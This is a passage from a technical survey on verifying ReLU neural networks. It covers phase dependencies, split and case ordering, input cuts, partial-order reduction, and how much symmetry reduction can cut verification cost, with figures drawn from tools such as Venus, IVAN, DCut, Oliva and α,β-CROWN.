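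Botoeva and colleagues use different tests within a layer and between layers. For two ReLUs in the same layer, they compute the range of each weighted sum at the points where the other is zero. With two inputs, these points form two lines. If the lines cross inside the input box, they divide it into four regions, one for each combination of phases. If they do not cross there, there are only three regions, so one combination is impossible.

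For ReLUs in consecutive layers, the test removes the earlier ReLU's contribution from the later one's bounds and checks whether 0 still lies between those bounds. Only an inactive earlier ReLU can force the later one's phase, because an active ReLU may still output a value close to 0. Botoeva and colleagues prove that dependencies between consecutive layers imply all dependencies between layers further apart.

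In Swisa and Katz's toy network, with x₂ between 0 and 1, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is inactive whenever ReLU(2x₁) is. Such a dependency also works in reverse. If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, then x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ 0, so ReLU(2x₁) must be active. Swisa and Katz write that splitting on ReLU(x₁ − x₂) first leaves the phase of ReLU(2x₁) undecided in both cases, which is not quite right, since it is undecided only when ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is inactive.

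Few dependencies exist at the start of a search, when most ReLUs are undecided and the bounds are loose. Venus, a tool by Botoeva and colleagues, therefore looks for new ones during the search and adds them as solver constraints. Botoeva and colleagues report that Venus was at least ten times as fast as competing tools in tests on ACAS Xu and on classifiers of digits and small photographs. Venus also divides the input set and uses sharper bounds than interval arithmetic, so dependencies account for only part of this gain.

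A follow-up, *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching* (2021), uses dependencies to choose each split, picking the ReLU whose phase would fix the phases of the most other ReLUs. The paper reports a 145 per cent performance gain over the best complete verifiers of the time on the fully connected networks from the first verification competition.

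### Choosing the next split

Partial-order reduction can pick any ordering from a class, because all of them give the same result. Two orders of splits also give the same verdict, but one can produce far more cases than the other.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that checks a network again after a small change to its weights, such as rounding them to save memory. IVAN keeps the tree of splits from the original proof, removes splits that hardly improved the bounds, and gives priority to those that worked well. It can safely rearrange the tree because splits commute.

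In the worked example for IVAN, which has four ReLUs, checking the changed network from scratch takes nine bound calculations. Starting from the finished cases of the old proof takes five, and starting from scratch with a better order of splits also takes five. Combining the two takes three. In experiments, IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as starting from scratch for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for ACAS Xu.

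Swisa and Katz used reinforcement learning to train a program to choose the splits. The program first imitated existing rules, then learned from its own searches. The penalty for each split was the number of further splits it led to, as a share of the largest number possible. They compared the program with three fixed rules in the verifier Marabou. Polarity prefers ReLUs whose intervals are most balanced around zero, BaBSR estimates how much each split would tighten the bounds, and Pseudo-Impact prefers ReLUs whose earlier splits had the largest effect. In the table, queries that reached the one-hour limit count as one hour.

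| Rule | ACAS Xu safety: solved of 170, average time | ACAS Xu robustness: solved of 2,970, average time |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 147, 693 s | 2,848, 328 s |
| Polarity | 143, 771 s | 2,826, 349 s |
| BaBSR | 145, 776 s | 2,794, 377 s |
| Pseudo-Impact | 107, 1,347 s | 2,407, 750 s |

The slowest rule took about twice as long as the others, so a poor choice of splits matters a lot. The learned rule took only 6 to 10 per cent less time than the best fixed one. These times exclude about two hours of training for each set of queries. All four rules used Pseudo-Impact for the first three levels of splits, so the comparison does not cover the choices that affect the most cases.

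Verifiers can also split the input set instead of the ReLUs, usually by halving the range of one input. In *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, Hjort and Rezine (2026) show why this can fail. Their example network computes the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1 as x + ReLU(y − x), and the verifier must prove that the output never exceeds 1. The ReLU changes phase along the diagonal x = y. However many times the verifier halves the ranges, some boxes still cross the diagonal, and the usual linear bounds cannot prove the limit on those boxes. A single cut along the diagonal fixes the ReLU's phase on each side and completes the proof.

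Their tool, DCut, derives such slanted cuts from the bounds of undecided ReLUs. They compared it on ACAS Xu with ReluVal, a 2018 tool that halves input ranges. On one problem, DCut needed 17,532 cases to finish the proof and ReluVal needed 621,592. On another, they needed 64 and 33,000. DCut needed fewer cases on 94 per cent of the problems but was faster on only 12 per cent, because it must solve linear programs for every cut. Ip and Dill's full canonicalisation likewise left fewer states to check but took longer.

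### Choosing which case to examine next

After a split, the verifier also has to decide which unfinished case to examine first. In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) give priority to the cases that seem most likely to contain a counterexample. Their tool, Oliva, estimates this likelihood from the number of splits already made and how far the computed bound falls short of the specification. One version always examines the case with the highest estimate, while another sometimes chooses a lower-ranked case, especially early on, in case the estimates are misleading.

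Across 690 problems, Oliva was up to 25 times as fast as existing tools on digit classifiers and up to 80 times as fast on classifiers of small photographs. The gains were largest for specifications that turned out to be false, because the verifier can stop at the first counterexample. When a specification is true, the verifier has to finish every case, so changing the order cannot shorten the proof.

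### Networks inside asynchronous processes

Partial-order reduction applies directly when networks are components of a system whose processes run asynchronously, without a common clock. In the 2014 model of Abdulla and colleagues, each process runs a deterministic program, and a step is one action on shared data plus the private computation that follows it. A forward pass on a process's own data is private computation, so it adds no orderings, whatever the size of the network.

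Suppose three robots each run a network on their own camera image and then send a message. If the messages go to three different recipients, the sends are independent, so a checker needs to explore only one of the six orderings. If all three go to one coordinator, the order of arrival may affect what the coordinator does. The Erlang checker treats two sends to the same process as dependent, so it explores all six.

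Symmetry could remove these orderings as well. If the coordinator waits for all three messages and passes them to a network that is exactly invariant under reordering, the coordinator's decision does not depend on their arrival order. A checker could then treat the three sends as independent, provided nothing else in the coordinator uses the order. Near invariance would not be enough, because a small difference in the network's output could change the decision.

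The processes must also be deterministic. A language model that chooses its words at random meets this condition only if the system fixes the random numbers in advance. Robots' movements can also be dependent when their programs exchange no messages and share no data, for example if two robots can enter the same corridor.

These checkers explore every ordering for one fixed set of starting data, whereas a network verifier covers a whole set of inputs. A combined tool could use partial-order reduction to choose one ordering from each class and then verify the resulting chain of networks for all inputs. If 720 orderings fell into ten classes, the tool would need ten network proofs instead of 720. If the inputs determine which steps are possible, the tool would first have to divide the input set accordingly. There seems to be no published test of such a combination.

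## How much verification cost symmetry can remove

Partial-order reduction does not reduce the work of proving a property of a single network, so any large saving would have to come from symmetry. The size of that saving depends on the symmetry group, the specification, and how much work a good verifier would do without symmetry.

### A cost account

Let C be the time a verifier needs for one query without symmetry. With symmetry, k queries about the same network take

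F + P + k(R + Q),

where F is the time to find the symmetry, P the time to prove it, R the time per query to restrict the search to representatives, and Q the time to check them.

If the designers built the symmetry in, F and P are close to zero. For an ordinary trained network, P usually means a proof about two copies of the network. Such proofs have at least become easier to write down. Ladner and colleagues report that VNN-LIB 2.0, unlike the previous version, lets a specification apply the same network several times. R corresponds to canonicalisation in model checking, but a network verifier can add the inequalities that define D at the start and use them whenever it computes bounds.

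Verifying a symmetric network only on the reduced input set D takes an amount of work Q that is at best about C/|G|, where C is the work of verifying it on the whole input set and |G| is the number of symmetries. The |G| transformed copies of D cover the whole input set, and the network should be about equally hard to verify on each copy.

Suppose a query takes 1,000 seconds and the group has eight elements. Checking D then takes at least about 125 seconds. If it takes 125 seconds and R is 25 seconds, the total is 150 seconds, so a network with built-in symmetry can be verified almost seven times faster. If the symmetry has to be proved first and the proof takes 5,000 seconds, the method saves time overall only from the sixth query.

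### When the quotient takes more or less than its share

The estimate C/|G| assumes that each case lies inside a single copy of D. A case that straddles a boundary between copies still needs checking. With mirror symmetry, if 20 per cent of the cases straddle the mirror line, the quotient has 60 per cent of the original cases instead of 50.

This loss is much greater for large groups. Suppose the order of a network's ten input numbers doesn't affect its output, and the verifier divides each number's range in two, which gives 1,024 boxes. Boxes with the same number of inputs in the upper half are equivalent, so the verifier has to check only 11. That is a 93-fold saving, although the group has 10!, or about 3.6 million, elements. With each range divided into ten, 10 billion boxes shrink to 92,378, a saving of about 108,000-fold. The saving approaches 10! only when the division is very fine.

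The quotient can also take less than C/|G|, because fewer ReLUs may be undecided on the smaller set. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) shows how a single inequality can settle several ReLUs. The network in its example computes ReLU(x₁ − 7x₂ + 6) − ReLU(5x₁ − x₂ − 7), with x₁ between −1 and 2 and x₂ between −2 and 1. Both ReLUs are undecided on this box. If the verifier assumes that the first is inactive, then x₁ is at most 1 and x₂ is at least 5/7. The second weighted sum is then below −2.7, so the second ReLU is inactive too. An inequality that defines D, such as x₁ ≥ x₂, can have the same effect.

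Only part of such a gain comes from symmetry. A verifier that doesn't use symmetry could still split the input set along the boundaries of D and search all |G| copies of D, which would take about |G| · Q. Any saving beyond a factor of |G| therefore comes from a good first split. In Hjort and Rezine's network for computing the larger of two numbers, the cut that completes the proof runs along the diagonal, which is also the line of reflection when the two inputs are swapped. After making this cut, a verifier has to check two cases, or only one if it uses symmetry.

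The shape of D can make each case slower to verify. Zhou and colleagues' first method, relaxed clipping, shrinks the input box to the smallest box that satisfies the new inequalities. This is fast, but it doesn't help with x₁ ≥ x₂ on the unit square, because the smallest box is still the whole square. Their second method, complete clipping, recomputes the bounds of individual neurons under the inequalities. One round of complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor, while a general linear-programming solver took 2.47 seconds, even though they stopped it after ten iterations.

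Complete clipping gives the best possible bound when there is one inequality. When there are several, it applies them one at a time and may miss a better bound that requires combining two. Nine inequalities between neighbours are enough to define sorted lists of ten numbers, so a verifier might get better bounds if it also included the other 36 inequalities between pairs.

### What a group is worth in splits

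Dividing 2ᴺ cases by |G| leaves 2 to the power N − log₂|G|, so a group is worth at most log₂|G| splits.

| Symmetry | Elements | Worth in splits |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror reflection | 2 | 1 |
| Rotations and reflections of a square | 8 | 3 |
| Rotations of an icosahedron | 60 | 5.9 |
| Reorderings of 10 objects | 3.6 million | 21.8 |
| Reorderings of 100 objects | about 10¹⁵⁸ | 525 |

The number of undecided ReLUs is usually much larger. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) reports an average of 278 in a small digit classifier when each pixel could change by up to 0.1. Zhou and colleagues mention a network with 800 to 1,600. A mirror reflection reduces the upper limit on cases for the digit classifier from 2²⁷⁸ to 2²⁷⁷.

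Real searches stay far below these limits, so it is fairer to compare the group's size with the number of cases a verifier visits. In Zhou and colleagues' figures for ACAS Xu, α,β-CROWN without clipping visited about 7.2 million cases for 138 proofs, an average of 52,000 per proof. A full tree with almost 16 levels of splits has about that many cases. Removing three of those levels would leave about 6,500 cases per proof, a useful saving.

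Symmetry reduction helps less on problems that are far from solvable within the time limit. Cutting the work by a factor of |G| is roughly equivalent to multiplying the time limit by |G|. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of a longer limit by running α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers with 500 to 16,634 ReLUs. Raising the limit from 30 to 2,000 seconds, a factor of 67, increased the share of images proved robust by zero to five percentage points, and between 20 and 58 per cent of the images remained undecided. A symmetry group of 60 elements would probably have produced a similarly small gain.

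Liao and colleagues made more progress with a different method, which treated only a few important ReLUs exactly and used this to tighten the bounds neuron by neuron. The share of undecided images fell to between 8 and 15 per cent, and verification averaged about 46 to 420 seconds per image.

### Continuous groups remove dimensions

A continuous group, such as all shifts and rotations of the plane, removes input dimensions, because the verifier can fix a variable such as a car's position. Shifts and rotations together normally remove three dimensions in the plane and six in space. The reduction can't be calculated by dividing by |G|, because the group has infinitely many elements.

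If a method divides each of n inputs into m ranges, removing d dimensions reduces the number of boxes from mⁿ to mⁿ⁻ᵈ. Planar shifts and rotations together remove three dimensions. With ten ranges per input, this reduces the number of boxes by a factor of 1,000, which offsets about ten rounds of splitting every box in two. With 20 ranges, the factor is 8,000. The reduction grows as the search becomes finer, whereas a finite group G never reduces the number of boxes by more than a factor of |G| in this way.

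Sibai and Mitra describe an example without a neural network, in which Maidens and colleagues computed the states from which two simple model cars could collide. Each car has two position coordinates and a heading, so the pair has six state variables, but three are enough to describe one car relative to the other. Switching to relative coordinates made the computation orders of magnitude faster.

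Removing dimensions can also help a verifier that splits on ReLUs. In a network with n inputs, the N ReLUs of the first layer divide the input space into at most C(N,0) + C(N,1) + … + C(N,n) regions, where C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N ReLUs. For 50 ReLUs, going from six inputs to three lowers this limit from about 18 million regions to 20,876, a factor of almost 900. With 3,072 inputs, all 2⁵⁰ on/off combinations of the ReLUs may be possible, and removing six dimensions does not lower that limit.

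Continuous symmetry is therefore most useful for networks with few inputs. The control benchmarks in the 2026 competition include networks with two to six inputs, while the classifiers of small photographs have 3,072. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) explains that verifiers of large networks generally split on ReLUs rather than on inputs, because the number of boxes grows quickly with the number of inputs.

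Designers have often already used symmetry to reduce the number of network inputs. Two aircraft at the same altitude have eight state variables: two position coordinates, a heading and a speed for each. An ACAS Xu network receives five: the distance between the aircraft, two relative angles and the two speeds. Symmetry under planar shifts and rotations removes the other three, so a verifier cannot remove them again.

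### Estimates by application

The savings below are rough estimates, except where a measurement is mentioned.

**Collision avoidance.** The remaining symmetry in ACAS Xu is mirror reflection, which exchanges left and right turns. A specification that covers all angles and restricts only the score for "clear of conflict" is symmetric, but "never turn left" is not. Each of the 45 networks handles one combination of five previous advisories and nine times until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Reflection turns a previous left turn into a right turn, so only the nine networks whose previous advisory was "clear of conflict" could be their own mirror images. The other 36 would form 18 pairs. If the symmetry were exact, the verifier would halve the total work by checking half the input set for those nine networks and the full set for one network in each pair.

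Ordinary training does not give the ACAS Xu networks exact mirror symmetry, and even exact symmetry would save little time. With clipping, α,β-CROWN proved 139 ACAS Xu specifications in about 150 seconds, or roughly one second each, so exact symmetry would save about half a second per proof. Proving the symmetry with two copies of the network would almost certainly take longer than that.

**Image classifiers.** Most photographs allow only mirror reflection, while microscope and satellite images often allow all eight symmetries of a square. Convolutional networks add some shifts, but *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* requires these to be multiples of the total stride, which is the product of the factors by which the layers shrink the image. Five layers that each halve the image have a total stride of 32, so an image 224 pixels wide and high has seven positions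 in each direction. Even if we ignore the edges, the resulting 49 shifts offset fewer than six splits.

Symmetry is expected to save no work on a single robustness query, because almost no photograph is left unchanged by a symmetry other than the identity. Reusing one proof for all eight orientations of a microscope slide could reduce the work by a factor of eight. Symmetry would hardly change the competition results, because most of the problems that the best verifier left unsolved in 2026 are robustness queries.

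**Point clouds and graphs** have the largest finite symmetry groups, and specifications such as "no molecule of this size scores above the limit" are invariant under the whole group. For ten interchangeable objects, the box counts above suggest that symmetry could reduce the work by a factor of roughly 100 to 100,000 for a method that divides the input set. For molecules with five atoms, the measured gain was about 13-fold on top of what a simpler rule had already saved.

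The symmetry group is smaller if the graph is fixed and only its node features vary, because a renumbering must then preserve the edges. It must also exchange only nodes whose features have the same permitted ranges. A ring of six identical nodes has 12 such renumberings, so symmetry can reduce the work by at most a factor of 12, equivalent to about 3.6 binary splits.

**Multi-agent control.** Suppose three identical drones fly in a plane, each with a position and a heading, and the specification is that no two collide. Shift and rotation symmetry reduces the nine state variables to six, and treating the drones as interchangeable saves up to another factor of six. With ten ranges per variable, the number of boxes falls from a billion to about 170,000 at best, a 6,000-fold saving. Fixed obstacles can break the continuous symmetry and leave only the factor of six. The largest saving measured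 with neural controllers was tenfold, on plans with many similar legs.

Gravity and a fixed target leave much less symmetry. One of Zhou and colleagues' hardest problems is to prove that a network brings a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane to a stable hover. α,β-CROWN did not finish in three days without clipping, but with complete clipping it finished in almost 22 hours, after 1.1 billion cases. The vehicle's left–right symmetry could cut that time to about 11 hours if both the controller and the function used to prove stability were exactly mirror-symmetric.

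**Language models.** A language model represents each name by its own list of numbers and does arithmetic on them, and nothing in this process makes names exactly interchangeable. If the model did treat all names alike, one check would cover all of the almost one billion versions of a prompt with three different names from a list of 1,000, which would offset about 30 splits. Names might then play the same role as Ip and Dill's data values, which let a finite check cover memory words of any size.

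A developer could enforce the symmetry by canonicalisation, in which software replaces the names with placeholders in order of appearance, runs the model and puts the names back. One check with placeholders would then cover every choice of names in that prompt, provided the specification treats all names alike. The model would lose any useful information the names carry, and the software would have to recognise names reliably, for example when "Paris" could be a person or a city.

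Current methods for certifying text models bound the effect of changing words instead of relying on symmetry. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) computes guarantees against synonym substitution at every position in a text, for two-layer models of width 64. In the safeNLP benchmark, the verifier checks the smallest box that contains the vectors for many rewordings of a sentence. If the rewordings include changed names, the proof covers those too, whether or not the classifier treats the names alike. Symmetry currently saves no verification time for large language models, because no verifier can handle them.

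### Better bounds and faster hardware

Clipping shows how much improving the bounds can save without using symmetry. The table gives the total number of cases and total time for three benchmarks from Zhou and colleagues. The times without clipping appear to come from the 2024 competition, so they may have been measured on different hardware.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping, improved order | Complete clipping |
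|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor stability | 142 million, 115 s | 66 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| Networks in computer systems | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

On the quadrotor benchmark, complete clipping reduced the number of cases as much as a group of 27 symmetries could (a square has only eight), but the time fell by only about a quarter. On the third benchmark, complete clipping used slightly fewer cases than relaxed clipping but took more than twice as long. A verifier that added the inequalities of D to every bound calculation could likewise save little time, or even take longer, despite handling fewer cases.

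Training can remove far more undecided ReLUs than would be needed to match the saving from most symmetry groups. In the 2018 digit classifier, a penalty that encouraged ReLUs to stay in one phase reduced the average number of undecided ones from 278 to 101. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) reports a comparison in which 43 to 65 per cent of neurons stayed in one phase with its method, and at most 11 per cent did with three other training methods. Both this kind of training and building in a symmetry change the network.

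Faster hardware speeds up verification by a constant factor, as does exploiting a finite symmetry group. The cases of a branch-and-bound search are largely independent, so eight graphics processors can in principle match the speedup from using the eight symmetries of a square. The processors also help when the specification has no symmetry.

Speedups from hardware and symmetry multiply as long as enough cases remain to use the hardware fully. Using symmetry to reduce 1,000 cases to 125 saves almost no time on a processor that handles thousands of cases at once.

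Savings from better bounds and from symmetry often overlap. In the small network that computes the distance between two numbers, either better bounds or symmetry alone cuts the proof from two cases to one, so using both saves nothing further. The savings multiply only if the cases that remain with better bounds are still spread over all the copies of D.

The saving from better bounds also tends to grow with the size of the network. If they settle a fifth of the undecided ReLUs, the saving is worth up to 20 splits when 100 are undecided and 200 when 1,000 are. A fixed symmetry group is worth the same number of splits at any size. Groups of reorderings are an exception because they grow with the number of objects the network receives. If each object adds 64 undecided ReLUs, reordering is worth 22 of 640 splits for ten objects and 525 of 6,400 for a hundred, so its share rises from about 3 to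 8 per cent.
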